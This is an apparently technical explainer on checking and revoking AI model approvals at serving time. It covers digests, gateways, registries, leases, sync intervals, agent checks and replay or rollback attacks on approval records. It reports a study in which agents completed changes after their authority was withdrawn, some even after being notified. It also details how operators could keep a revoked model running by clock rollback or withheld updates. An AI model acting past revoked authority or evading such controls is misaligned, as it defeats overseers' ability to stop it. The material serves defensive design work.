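# Verifying and revoking approved AI models at serving time

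## What has to be checked before an AI model answers

Most people use AI models as a service. A company copies a trained model onto its servers, which run it each time a request arrives and send back the answer. Engineers call this serving, or inference. Usually someone, perhaps a firm's risk committee or a regulator, has already approved the model for this use. Checks at serving time ensure that the servers run only approved models and stop running a model if its approval is revoked.

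A model can lose its approval soon after release. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic shut off its newest model, Claude Fable 5, within days of launch because of a government order (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Withdrawing approval does not change a model's files, so they still pass every authenticity test they passed before. A server that receives no other information will keep using them to answer.

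A server therefore has to check that the model is the approved one and that the approval is still current. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, asked how people who receive a model's predictions could be confident that the audited version produced them. Even a complete answer to that question would not show whether the auditors had since withdrawn their approval.

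### Telling one model from another

A model is stored as several files, including the weights (the numbers produced by training), configuration files and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model processes. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, called a digest, or a weight digest when the file contains weights. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single byte gives a different one. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. An operator can therefore check whether a server holds the approved model by computing the digest of its files and comparing it with the one on record. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry group's guide, recommends that a model with many files have a manifest listing the digest of each one. A root digest computed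 over the manifest can then identify the whole model.

Comparing digests shows whether two model files are identical, but not how much the models differ. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new examples, changes the weights and therefore the digest. Quantization also changes the digest, because it rounds the weights to fewer bits to save memory. A model of 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at four bits. A quantized copy may behave almost exactly like the original, while a fine-tuned copy may have lost the refusals that earned the approval, but neither copy's digest will match the approved one. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the approval extends to each copy, so the Coalition's guide calls for producers to provide a new signature for every derived model.

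A signature links a digest to a signer, who creates the signature with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this signer vouched for exactly these files. The Coalition for Secure AI advises treating each signature as a claim by a particular party and letting whoever runs the model decide whose claims to trust. The chip company NVIDIA has signed every model in its public catalogue since March 2025. But a signature remains valid even if the signer later withdraws approval of the model. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older revision from the same signer, and it will pass the signature check.

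Attestation here means a hardware-signed report of the software or model that a machine has loaded. A chip in the machine signs the report with a private key that the chip's maker installed. This helps someone who wants to know what is loaded but does not control the machine and has no particular reason to trust its owner.

### The path of one request

A company can route its AI traffic through a gateway, a server that checks each request before it reaches a model. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's gateway, which serves more than 12,000 developers and over 100 models. When an employee puts a question to a coding assistant, the gateway establishes who is asking, reads the model's name from the request, looks it up in a registry and applies the access rules. It attaches the credential that the model's vendor requires only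 after these checks. Employees hold no vendor credentials of their own, so they cannot bypass the gateway. The gateway returns the same error message for unknown and forbidden models, which keeps callers from discovering models that the company has hidden from them.

PayPal controls this gateway, and a vendor such as Anthropic controls another in front of its own models. When the model runs at an outside vendor, the customer's gateway sends a model name and receives text, so it has no files to hash. The model that answers is also not always the one named. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests, and it passes the requests they flag to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It tells the user when this happens, and at launch it said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Unless the gateway also checks which model replied, a customer using Fable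 5 will get some answers from Opus 4.8, even if the customer never approved Opus 4.8 or has withdrawn approval.

The host behind the gateway is a server with the model's weights in memory. It can hash the weight files, but often it does not. In KServe, open-source software for running models on clusters of servers, a helper program usually downloads the weights at start-up from an address in a storage bucket or on a public model hub. According to Kliukovkin, nothing then checks that the downloaded weights are the ones the operator intended, so whoever controls the address can change the model. Kliukovkin has proposed that the helper check the digest and refuse to start the server if it does not match, and the KServe community is reviewing the design.

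Such a check runs once, at loading. The gate in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) also runs once, before deployment, when it examines signatures and other evidence and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. A host may then answer requests for weeks, and withdrawing approval on the second day has no effect unless something triggers another check. Kliukovkin's proposal assumes an honest operator and sound system software, and it protects that operator against tampered storage. It gives a regulator very little protection against an operator who wants to run a forbidden model, because the operator can delete the check.

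The request finally reaches the chip that does the arithmetic. The chip handles arrays of numbers and instructions for multiplying them, and has no access to the user's identity or purpose. In principle, it could be designed to run only with a signed permission for the weights in its memory. The operator would find that check harder to remove, because the manufacturer holds the keys that authorise changes to the chip's internal software. So far, chips with this check are only proposals.

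### What an approval record contains

All of these checks rely on a registry, the authoritative record of which models are approved, for what uses, and which have lost approval. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more loosely. It proposes national databases in which developers would enter each advanced model before deployment, with details such as its size, training data and test results. Companies that use a model would be expected to verify that it is registered. But the proposal deliberately leaves out any licensing requirement, so an entry would show only that a model exists and who is responsible for it. Developers would revisit entries only twice a year, which may be enough for oversight but is far too slow for stopping a model.

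*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) comes closer to an approval record. This single-author proposal, which no regulator has put into operation, would license a deployment rather than a model. A license would cover specific weights used in a specific hospital, for a specific clinical task, under a specific form of human supervision. The signed certificate would hold an identifier for the deployment and its scope, the version of the policy applied, the outcome with any conditions, a digest of the audit file, an expiry date and a revocation status. Before a server could rely on the certificate, it would need a separate entry for the digest of the weights, which Saparning's list lacks. Without that digest, a host cannot match the certificate to its files. The server would also have to receive later revocations by another route, because the status in a signed document is only current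 at signing. Saparning provides for this by publishing revocations separately.

A record that the gateway and the host could both use would have at least these fields.

| Field | Example of an entry | Where a check can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | Root digest of the model's manifest | Host; in principle the chip |
| Version | The name and release number that requests use | Gateway |
| Permitted use | Internal coding help, no medical advice | Gateway, as far as the calling application reveals its purpose |
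| Permitted users | Staff of one department | Gateway, after login |
| Safeguards | Names and versions of the filters that must run beside the model | Whichever server runs the filters |
| Dates | Approved on, lapses on, withdrawn on | Any point with a reliable clock |

The record needs a safeguards field because the same model can be served with different safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with its classifiers in place, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a third arrangement for biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones on. If the weight files are identical, their digests are too, and a host that compares only digests cannot tell Fable 5 from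 Mythos 5. Each arrangement therefore needs its own record. Safeguards can also change under the same product name. The Free Press Journal reported that Fable 5 had a newly trained classifier when it returned to service.

A field is only as reliable as the check used to verify it. The order against Fable 5 concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

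### Allowlists and blocklists

An enforcement point is any gateway, host or chip that can refuse to run a model. It may apply the registry as an allowlist, which permits only the listed models, or as a blocklist, which permits every model except those listed.

Changing one byte of a revoked model's files gives the altered copy a new digest. A blocklist of digests lets that copy through, whereas an allowlist refuses it, as it does any unlisted model. A blocklist of digests is therefore nearly useless against anyone trying to evade it, though it still catches an honest operator who doesn't know the model was revoked. With an allowlist, however, every legitimate update must wait for an entry before it can run. PayPal's gateway combines the two approaches, using model names. It rejects any model missing from its catalogue, and administrators can then allow or block a listed model for particular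 business units.

A revoked model still runs if the check uses an out-of-date copy of the allowlist, which still contains the model, or of the blocklist, which does not yet contain it.

### Old information and missing information

Staleness is the age of the approval information that an enforcement point uses. If a host decides at noon using a copy of the registry made at 11:40, its information is twenty minutes old. If the approver withdrew the model at 11:50, the host will still serve it. PayPal's gateway shows administrators both the policy revision they have saved and the one in force, so they can see the gap.

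Revocation delay runs from the decision to withdraw approval until the last enforcement point stops running the model. It includes staleness, the time taken to enter the decision in the registry, and the time taken to deal with in-flight work, meaning requests, sessions and agent tasks that began before the revocation reached the enforcement point. PayPal's gateway carries voice calls of up to 30 minutes, so a system that checked approval only at the start of a call could leave a revoked model talking to a customer for that long.

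Sometimes a check cannot be completed because the registry is unreachable or the reply makes no sense. A system fails open if it keeps serving in that case, and fails closed if it stops. PayPal's gateway rejects requests when the service that makes its access decisions is down, but lets them through when only its measurement service has failed. Kliukovkin's design refuses to start a server even when the signature is missing, since an attacker who controls the storage could delete it. Kliukovkin accepts that the same attacker can then keep servers from starting.

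The label "fail closed" can be misleading, though. PayPal's gateway stops when it has no policy answer, but if a new set of policies fails to load, it keeps using the last good set. This is sensible, because otherwise a typing error would take AI tools away from the whole company. However, if the broken update contains a withdrawal, the withdrawal has no effect until someone repairs the update.

In a hypothetical fleet, 500 hosts run the same model and together answer 2,000 requests a second, or four per host. The approver then revokes the model. Until the revocation reaches a host, the fleet continues to give 2,000 answers a second from the revoked model. If 499 hosts then stop at once, the remaining host will give 14,400 more answers in the next hour at its usual rate. The delay is therefore measured until the last host stops, not until the average host does.

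Sasidharan and colleagues tested their gateway on two small servers at about 2,260 requests a second, a realistic volume for a large company. The gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds per request, and no more than 11 milliseconds for 99% of requests. It decides from its own copy of the policies, so these figures don't include the time needed to query a distant registry for every request.

### Copies out of reach

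Revocation reaches only the copies served through an enforcement point. Even when a developer keeps control of the weights, several companies may serve the model through their own gateways. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services first, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow. Withdrawing a model sold through four companies is complete only once all four have acted.

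Bluemke and colleagues observe that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot verify how people use the model and has no technical means of preventing misuse; a licence may allow the developer to sue, but only after the misuse has happened and only if the developer finds out. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), which examines how institutions admit outside software and models, adds that revocation may be difficult even inside an organisation once staff have cached a model, built it into other systems or fine-tuned it into a new one. In the example, all 500 hosts might stop within a second of the withdrawal while a copy on a private machine kept running.

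## Four ways to check approval and how long each lets a revoked model run

Let d be the time between deciding to withdraw a model and publishing that decision in the registry, and r the time between a host's refusing new requests and finishing its in-flight work. Every design's revocation delay includes both. There are four ways to get the revocation from the registry to the hosts, and they differ greatly in how long they can take.

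### How each design works

With periodic sync, each host downloads the registry every T seconds, checks the signature and replaces its old copy. When a request comes in, the host looks up the model in that copy without contacting any other service. The delay is longest when a revocation appears just after a download has begun, because that download misses it. The host then waits T seconds to start the next download and takes p seconds to fetch and apply it, so the longest delay is d + T + p + r. If the revocation is equally likely to appear at any point in the interval, the average wait for the next download is T/2 and the average delay is d + T/2 + p + r.

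That average is right for a single host, or for a fleet whose hosts all sync at the same moment. Most operators would rather stagger the syncs so that the hosts don't all contact the registry at once. Some host will then nearly always have synced just before a revocation, so the last host to stop takes close to the maximum time.

With a per-request check, the host sends the model's digest to the registry each time a request arrives, and serves or refuses the request according to the signed reply. If the host doesn't cache replies, the delay is d + r, plus the few milliseconds a reply spends on the network. To reduce load on the registry, the host may cache each reply for c seconds. If the registry sends an approval just before the revocation, the host keeps using it for c seconds, so the longest delay is d + c + r.

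A short-lived approval is a signed statement that a model may run until a certain time, L seconds after signing. The host serves the model while the statement is valid and asks for a new one before it expires. To revoke the model, the registry stops signing. The longest delay is d + L + r, which occurs when the registry signs an approval just before the revocation appears. The formula has no p because the host checks the expiry time against its clock and has nothing to fetch.

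With pushed revocation, the registry keeps an open connection to each host and sends each revocation as soon as it is published. Here p is the time to deliver and apply the message. The delay is d + p + r if the message arrives, and has no limit if it doesn't. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes how the Andrew file system handled this problem. Its server notified workstations when a file changed, but the workstations also checked with the server every ten minutes in case a notification had been lost. An approval registry that did the same would have the short delay of push when messages arrive and the delay of periodic sync when they don't.

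The table applies these formulas to the fleet of 500 hosts and 2,000 requests a second, assuming 60 seconds for publication, 5 seconds to fetch and apply an update, and 30 seconds for in-flight work to finish.

| Design | Longest delay | Setting | In the example | Registry traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic sync | d + T + p + r | T = 15 minutes | 995 seconds | 0.56 fetches a second |
| Short-lived approval | d + L + r | L = 5 minutes | 390 seconds | At least 1.7 renewals a second |
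| Per-request check, cached | d + c + r | c = 10 seconds | 100 seconds | About 49 lookups a second |
| Per-request check, uncached | d + r | c = 0 | 90 seconds | 2,000 lookups a second |
| Pushed revocation | d + p + r, if the message arrives | None | 95 seconds | 500 messages per revocation |

In the last three rows, the 60 seconds of publication time make up most of the delay. An operator who already caches replies for only ten seconds would gain very little by dropping the cache. Shortening the paperwork between the decision to revoke a model and the registry update would help more.

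### Requests, lookups and waiting time

At 2,000 requests a second, the delay from a 15-minute (900-second) sync interval alone lets through up to 1.8 million requests after the revocation appears in the registry, and 900,000 on average. If the hosts stagger their syncs, the total is near 900,000 every time, because some hosts stop early and others late. In return, the registry handles only 0.56 fetches a second, about one for every 3,600 lookups that an uncached per-request check would need.

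Lookups also make users wait. In a chat service, the delay people notice is the time to first token, the pause before any text appears. If that pause is normally 500 milliseconds, a registry in the same data centre that replies in 5 milliseconds adds 1%, and one on another continent that replies in 100 milliseconds adds 20%. The host can hide this delay by processing the prompt during the lookup and holding back the first token until the registry replies. The user then waits no longer than usual, as long as the lookup finishes within the half second. If the model has been revoked, the chips waste half a second of computation, but no text leaves the host.

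The bigger drawback of a per-request check is that the service depends on the registry being up. Suppose the hosts and the registry are each up 99.9% of the time and fail independently. If the hosts fail closed, users get answers only when both are up, which is 0.999 × 0.999 = 99.8% of the time. The drop from 99.9% to 99.8% adds about 43 minutes of outage in 30 days, or about 5.2 million refused requests at 2,000 requests a second.

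An operator who revokes one model a month would therefore refuse 5.2 million legitimate requests to stop at most 1.8 million illegitimate ones. This seems a poor tradeoff for a model withdrawn over a minor fault in its tax advice, but it may be justified for one withdrawn because it helps people break into hospitals.

A second copy of the registry would reduce downtime. If the two copies fail independently and either can answer a check, both are down only about one second in a million. But a revocation entered in one copy may be slow to reach the other, and d has to include that delay.

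### Leases

Short-lived approvals are an old idea. Gray and Cheriton called them leases and designed them for file servers, where many workstations keep local copies of the same files. A workstation that fetches a program file also receives a lease of, say, ten seconds. Until the lease expires, the workstation can run its own copy without contacting the server. After that, it has to check with the server again. When somebody installs a new version, the server first sends every leaseholder a request to give up the old one. If a workstation doesn't reply, the server waits for its lease to expire before making the change, so that no workstation uses an outdated file.

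A registry can't follow this procedure exactly, because an approver who wants to stop a dangerous model will not ask the hosts for consent. But it can use the same rule for deciding when a change is complete. Once every host has either acknowledged the revocation or had its approval expire, no host can still be accepting requests for the model. The registry can establish this without reaching the hosts that haven't responded.

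The usable term of a lease is slightly shorter than its stated term. Gray and Cheriton subtract the time the lease takes to arrive and an allowance for disagreement between clocks. Clock errors are dangerous when the host's clock runs slow, because the host keeps serving after its approval has lapsed, or when the registry's clock runs fast, because the registry declares the approval lapsed too early. The opposite errors only cause extra renewals. Without the allowance, d + L + r understates the longest delay by the size of the clock error.

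A shorter lease stops a revoked model sooner but requires more frequent renewals. If a host receives R requests a second and the usable term is t seconds, one renewal covers 1 + Rt requests on average, or 41 at four requests a second and a ten-second term. At those values, the whole fleet would need about 49 renewals a second instead of 2,000 lookups. A revoked model would handle about 20,000 further requests, compared with up to 1.8 million under the 15-minute sync.

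Gray and Cheriton found a similar pattern when they recorded one workstation's file accesses as it recompiled a program on V, a research operating system. A ten-second lease cut the messages needed to keep files consistent to 10% of the number needed when checking every read. The server's total load was within 5% of what it would have been with leases that never expired, so longer leases could have reduced it only slightly more. They used a mathematical model, not measurements, for cases where several machines shared files. Approvals should be an easier case than files, since hosts read them constantly and approvers rarely change them.

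A model approval is most like what the same paper calls an installed file, a standard command or library that is widely read but rarely changed. The server periodically broadcasts one lease renewal for all such files, leaving out any file that is about to change. It doesn't need to keep track of who holds a lease. A registry could likewise broadcast a signed list of approved models every few seconds, and revoke a model by leaving it off.

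Two later studies bear on whether leases work outside a single laboratory network. *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*, by Yin, Alvisi and colleagues, developed a variant for large networks and simulated it on a record of web traffic, where it cut the server's messages by 40% compared with a standard algorithm. *Nexus* (2026), which presents software for connecting AI agents across devices, timed the expiry of real leases. In ten paired runs, network routes whose five-second leases the software renewed every two seconds stayed available in all 240 observations. Routes without renewal were first found missing between 5.004 and 5.289 seconds after registration. This is close to the five-second lease, but the test checked only the list of routes, and a host would also need time to stop its work.

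### When a host cannot reach the registry

If the link between a host and the registry breaks, the host receives nothing whether or not the approver has just revoked the model, so it has to behave the same way in both cases. If it keeps serving, it may be serving a revoked model, and if it stops, it may be turning users away from an approved one.

No protocol can avoid this, because it follows from a theorem by the computer scientists Gilbert and Lynch. They proved that when messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, no system can guarantee both availability (every request gets a response) and atomic consistency (the system behaves as if there were only one up-to-date copy of the data). *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) examines the theorem in detail.

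Accepting slightly old information does not avoid the problem either. *A Unified, Practical, and Understandable Model of Non-transactional Consistency Levels* (2024) finds that a system cannot stay fully available during a network split and also guarantee bounded staleness, meaning that a copy is never older than some fixed limit. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021) treats a broken link as the extreme case of a slow one, which is a helpful way to think about leases. The lifetime L is how much delay the operator will tolerate before giving up availability. The host behaves as though the link were only slow for L seconds, and then it stops.

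The formulas all hold only if the host either completes a fresh check or stops when T, L or c runs out. If the host fails open, meaning it keeps serving after a failed check, the length of the outage replaces T, so there is no upper bound on how long a revoked model can run. A fleet that fails open and loses contact with the registry for six hours would let through 43 million requests to a revoked model. An attacker who can block the lookups can prolong the outage for as long as they like.

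An operator can fail open without choosing to. A host that keeps its last copy of the registry when a download fails is failing open, much as PayPal's gateway does when a new set of policies will not load. Pushed revocation inherently fails open, because a host cannot tell whether a revocation message was lost or never sent.

Both designs can be fixed. With periodic sync, the host can refuse to use any copy signed more than A seconds ago, which limits the delay to d + A + r even when downloads fail. With push, the registry can send a regular heartbeat that carries the number of the latest revocation. A host that sees a gap in the numbers fetches the revocations it missed, and a host that receives no heartbeat for A seconds stops. Either fix is in effect a lease. Any design that guarantees a limit on the delay needs a timer that stops the host when nothing arrives.

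The timer doesn't have to make the service fragile if hosts renew their approvals well before expiry. If approvals last an hour and hosts renew them every ten minutes, each host has at least 50 minutes left when the registry goes down, so a 43-minute outage stops no host that was already running. A host that restarts during the outage without a saved valid approval has to wait. While the registry is up, a revocation reaches each host at its next renewal, within ten minutes. The full hour matters only when a revocation and an outage coincide, but nobody can rule that out, so the shortest limit this operator can promise a regulator is an hour plus d and r.

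The lifetime can also depend on risk. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes this for AI agents' permissions. Each permission lasts for a fixed time allowance divided by a risk weight, so an agent might be allowed to read for 60 minutes but write for only 20. A registry could approve a low-risk model for a day at a time, but make a model with serious hacking ability stop within a minute if its approval can't be renewed.

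### Choosing the sync interval

More frequent syncs cost money and less frequent ones let a revoked model do more harm. Let k be the cost of one sync of the whole fleet. Syncing every T seconds then costs k/T a second. Let λ be the number of revocations a second, a very small number, and h the harm done per second while the fleet serves a revoked model. Each revocation leaves the model running for an extra T/2 seconds on average, so the expected harm is λhT/2 a second. The total cost per second is

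k/T + λhT/2.

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −k/T² + λh/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2k/(λh)).

Suppose a sync costs $0.01, the approver revokes one model in 30 days, and a revoked model does $1 of harm a second. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds, so T is the square root of 51,840, or about 228 seconds. Over the month, syncs would cost about $114, and the expected harm would also be about $114, because the two are always equal at the best interval. A 15-minute interval would save $85 on syncs but add $336 of expected harm. Rough estimates are good enough for ordinary cases because, with the square root, the best interval only halves if the harm is four times as large.

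The formula can be badly misleading for rare, catastrophic harm. It weights the harm from a revocation by how often revocations happen, so rarer revocations lead to longer sync intervals. At one revocation in ten years, with the other figures unchanged, the interval is 42 minutes. That may be acceptable if the model was revoked for giving bad tax advice. But if the approver revoked it because it could help someone make a biological weapon, a single answer in the first minute may do all the harm, and no later sync will undo it. Multiplying h by half the interval is not a useful estimate of such harm, because the harm does not build up at a steady h dollars a second.

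Raising h a millionfold to reflect the stakes would cut the 42 minutes to about 2.5 seconds. However, nobody has data on the harm or frequency of catastrophes that have not happened, so the result would be as much a guess as the inputs. The formula also minimises an average over many revocations, which is of little use to an operator who will face only one.

For such models it makes more sense to set the longest tolerable delay first and calculate the sync interval T from it. If the limit is five minutes and d, p and r are 60, 5 and 30 seconds, T can be at most 205 seconds. If the limit is one minute, no sync interval is short enough, because publication alone takes the full minute.

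### Counting requests instead of seconds

With a fixed lifetime, a faster host gives more answers before its approval lapses. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes limiting the number of operations instead. Each credential, the digital token that proves permission, is good for n operations, after which the holder has to ask for a new one. If the holder has used k operations when the credential is revoked, it can perform at most n − k more, and so never more than n, however fast it works.

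Parakhin, an engineer at the identity-management company Okta, compared the four designs in a simulation. An agent lost its authority at the start but kept making 100 calls per tick, an abstract unit of time. Pushed revocation let through 500 unauthorised calls, a check every 23 ticks let through 2,400, a 60-tick lease let through 6,000, and a limit of 50 operations let through 50.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem. Nothing in that scenario is random, so the program only calculates the formulas, and the 120-fold gap between the last two follows from the choice of 60 ticks and 50 operations. The exact match that Parakhin reports for the check every 23 ticks also depends on a network delay of one tick, although the scenario specifies five. In a second scenario, with ten slower agents acting at random, the operation limit let through 32 calls on average, compared with 30 for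 the lease and 15 for push. The argument for counting operations depends on the proof, which is simple and sound.

In the example fleet, a limit of 50 requests per host would admit at most 25,000 requests after revocation and would require 40 renewals a second. However, it would not limit how long after revocation those requests could run. A spare host that receives no traffic keeps its 50 requests indefinitely and might use them months later, when somebody puts it into service to cover for a failure. The limit therefore also needs an expiry date. Parakhin also concedes that an attacker could choose the n most damaging operations. Some designs for offline chips ration work in a similar way.

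### Work that began before the revocation

For an ordinary chat reply, r is a matter of seconds. The host can let the reply finish or cut it off to bring r close to zero. A harder case is an agent, an AI model that works through a long task by calling tools, such as a code editor or a payment service, and may run for hours.

The operator can check the model's approval once per session, before each step (that is, each call to the model), or before each tool call. In a two-hour task with 400 model calls and 100 tool calls, checking only at the start lets a revoked model run for up to two hours. Checking before each step cuts that to the length of one model call, about 18 seconds. If each lookup takes 5 milliseconds, the 400 lookups add two seconds to the task. That delay is so small that checking only once per session is hard to defend, at least when the registry is nearby.

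Checking before each tool call needs only 100 lookups. A revoked model can keep producing text between calls, but it cannot act on the outside world. This check also stops any action that the model chose before the revocation but the software has not yet carried out. The check before each step misses such actions, so the two checks work well together.

Most research on this problem concerns a user who withdraws an agent's permission rather than an approver who withdraws the model itself, but the unfinished actions are much the same in both cases. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares checks at the start of a workflow, at each access to data and at completion, and favours checking at each access because agents work so fast. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a call that was valid as the first step of a task may be invalid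 as the fiftieth. It also warns that people who have to reauthorise too often get tired and grant broad standing permissions. That is a good reason to keep humans out of routine checks, but not a reason to avoid automatic lookups.

An operator can tell an agent to stop, but this doesn't work reliably for every model. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested five models on 18 office and software tasks. The instructions allowed a change only while its approval, and the conditions behind that approval, still held. Partway through, the experimenter withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. When the agents received no signal, most went ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. Much of this was not disobedience, because in 22 of the 36 runs none of the agent's tools would have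 revealed the change. When the agents received a notice, the figures fell to 1 and 0. But two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5-7B, still went ahead in 10 and 15 runs, Qwen mostly because it had sent the change before the notice could arrive.

A notice is therefore useful but cannot replace enforcement. Santos-Grueiro puts the check in the service that carries out the change and runs it when the change is made. No unauthorised change went through with this check in place, but the experiment guaranteed this result by judging changes by the same rule that the service enforced. The real finding is that the monitor added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds compared with a simpler direct check, on operations that took about 50 milliseconds in all.

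*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) explains that if the system checks approval first and acts afterwards, a revocation can happen in between, so the check and the action have to form a single indivisible step. This is hard when the approval sits in one service and the action happens in another. For that case, Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation, a permit for one exact action that expires after a set time. A reservation is a form of lease and has the same weakness, since one issued just before the revocation remains usable for its whole lifetime plus twice the largest clock error.

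Queues cause a related problem, because an agent may leave instructions that other programs carry out long after it has stopped. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), each authorised action carries a number, the authority epoch, which goes up when the agent's authority changes. A queued action with an old number needs a new authorisation. For model approvals, the registry could raise the number at each revocation, and the services that act on an agent's instructions would reject anything the revoked model had left in the queue.

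A request authorised before a revocation may still go through after every server has applied the revocation. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, demonstrated this in Kafka, software that stores and passes on streams of messages. He paused a request just after Kafka had authorised it, deleted the permission, and waited until every server in the group had applied the deletion. When he released the request, Kafka still wrote its data. He prevented this with a gate that blocks new use of the permission and waits out r, reporting the revocation as finished only when earlier requests have ended. The gate worked for one kind of write on a fixed set of servers, without delaying unrelated requests.

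*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how an operator who cancels an agent's task, revokes its credential and sees its process exit can wrongly conclude that the agent's work has stopped. If the agent had already placed a job in another company's queue, a worker there can still carry it out. In the paper's small test suite, runs that relied on cancellation alone accepted a late action of this kind, and so did a run that only stopped issuing new permissions. Runs that also blocked the action at its destination refused it. The paper's protocol reports the result as stopped, not stopped or indeterminate. A service that fails to reply counts as indeterminate, however long the operator waits.

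An operator who measures revocation delay should treat an unresponsive service the same way. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a request that times out. Revoking the permission prevents a second attempt, but only the service that received the request can confirm whether the first one succeeded. Revocation also can't retrieve information that the request has already delivered.

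## How an old approval can be passed off as current

The delay formulas assume that messages arrive unaltered and that clocks are accurate. An attacker who wants to keep a revoked model running can interfere with both without forging a signature. If the registry signs a statement approving a model on Monday and withdraws the approval on Tuesday, the statement's signature will still verify on Wednesday because the statement is genuine.

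### Replays, rollbacks and withheld updates

In a replay, the attacker records a genuine reply and sends it again later. For example, when the host asks on Wednesday whether it may run the model, the attacker intercepts the question and returns the "approved" reply recorded on Monday. In a rollback, the attacker replaces the host's copy of the registry with an older one that still lists the model. With even less effort, the attacker can block new copies of the registry, or keep sending the one the host already has, so that the host never learns the approval was withdrawn. The *Security* page of The Update Framework, a project that protects software updates, calls this an indefinite freeze attack.

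The attacker may control part of the network or a mirror, a server from which hosts download copies of the registry. The attacker may also be the host's own operator, who loses money on every request the host refuses. The operator can set the clock back, restore the disk from an old backup or cut the link to the registry. The operator needs these methods when the check runs somewhere they cannot alter it, such as inside a chip. Otherwise, they could just delete the check.

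### Nonces, version numbers and expiry dates

The usual defence against replay is a nonce, a random number used once. The host sends a nonce with its request, and the registry includes it in the signed reply. Monday's reply contains Monday's nonce, so the host rejects it if it is replayed on Wednesday. Because the registry receives the nonce only with the request, a signed reply containing that nonce cannot be older than the request.

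The drawback of nonces is that every query needs a new signature. With a check on every request, the example fleet would need 2,000 signatures a second, and the signing key would have to be on a networked machine, where an intruder might steal it. Hosts also cannot share replies, so nonces are a poor fit for a list that the registry broadcasts to every host.

Version numbers stop rollbacks with very little overhead. The registry raises the number with each change, and the host stores the highest number it has received and rejects anything lower. However, a newly installed host has no stored number, so it will accept any old copy with a valid signature, as will a host whose operator has restored its disk from a backup. Version numbers also don't help detect withheld updates, because on most days no approval changes and the number normally stays the same.

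Expiry dates limit how long an attacker can exploit withheld updates, because each copy of the list is valid only for a set time. If the registry re-signs the current list every minute and each copy expires after five minutes, an attacker who blocks new copies can keep a host on an old one for at most five minutes. The example fleet could serve up to 600,000 requests in that time.

The host checks an approval's expiry date against a clock, so an operator who sets that clock back an hour can make a five-minute approval last 65 minutes. The Update Framework lists wrong clocks among its open questions, because many users' clocks are wrong even without an attack.

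A host can check that an approval is current without knowing the date. It sends the registry a nonce, starts a timer at that moment, and treats the reply as valid until the timer reaches 300 seconds. The timer only has to run at the right speed. If each of the 500 hosts does this once a minute, the registry signs about eight replies a second instead of 2,000. After a restart, the host must complete a new exchange before it serves anything. If the host is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that its operator can pause, the timer must run in hardware that the pause does not affect. Otherwise, the operator could pause the machine on Monday and resume it on Wednesday with four minutes of approval left.

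### How The Update Framework separates its signatures

Version numbers and expiry dates work best together, and The Update Framework shows how to combine them. Its developers began work in late 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software. Uptane, a standard for updating the software in cars, uses The Update Framework's four signing roles.

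In a registry of AI models, the targets role would sign the approvals file, which lists the digest of every approved model. A large registry might have several such files, perhaps one from a regulator and another from a hospital. The snapshot role signs a list of each file's current version number. The timestamp role signs a small file containing the hash of the latest snapshot. The root role signs the list of keys that the other roles use. Each of these files has its own version number and expiry date.

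The snapshot prevents a mix-and-match attack. Without it, an attacker could send a host the hospital's current file and an old regulator file that still approves the model. Both signatures would be valid, although the registry never published those two versions together.

The key that approves models should be kept offline, in a safe or a special device. But proving that the list is current takes a new signature every minute or so, which requires an automatic process with a key that is always online. The Update Framework therefore has a separate timestamp file, signed with an online key that can be used only to confirm which snapshot is the latest. A thief who steals that key cannot approve a model. Frequent polling also uses little bandwidth, because hosts download nothing further if the timestamp file has not changed.

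Suppose the approver withdraws a model by signing version 42 of the approvals file, which omits it. The registry then issues snapshot 108, which lists version 42, and timestamp 9,001, which contains the hash of snapshot 108. A host whose latest timestamp is 9,000 downloads the new one and checks its signature, version number and expiry date. It then downloads the snapshot and checks that its hash matches the timestamp, and downloads the approvals file and checks that its version matches the snapshot. The file doesn't contain the model's digest, so the host stops serving the model. An attacker can prevent this in several ways, but each works only temporarily.

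| What the attacker sends | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| An approvals file with the model added back | The approver's signature is missing or invalid |
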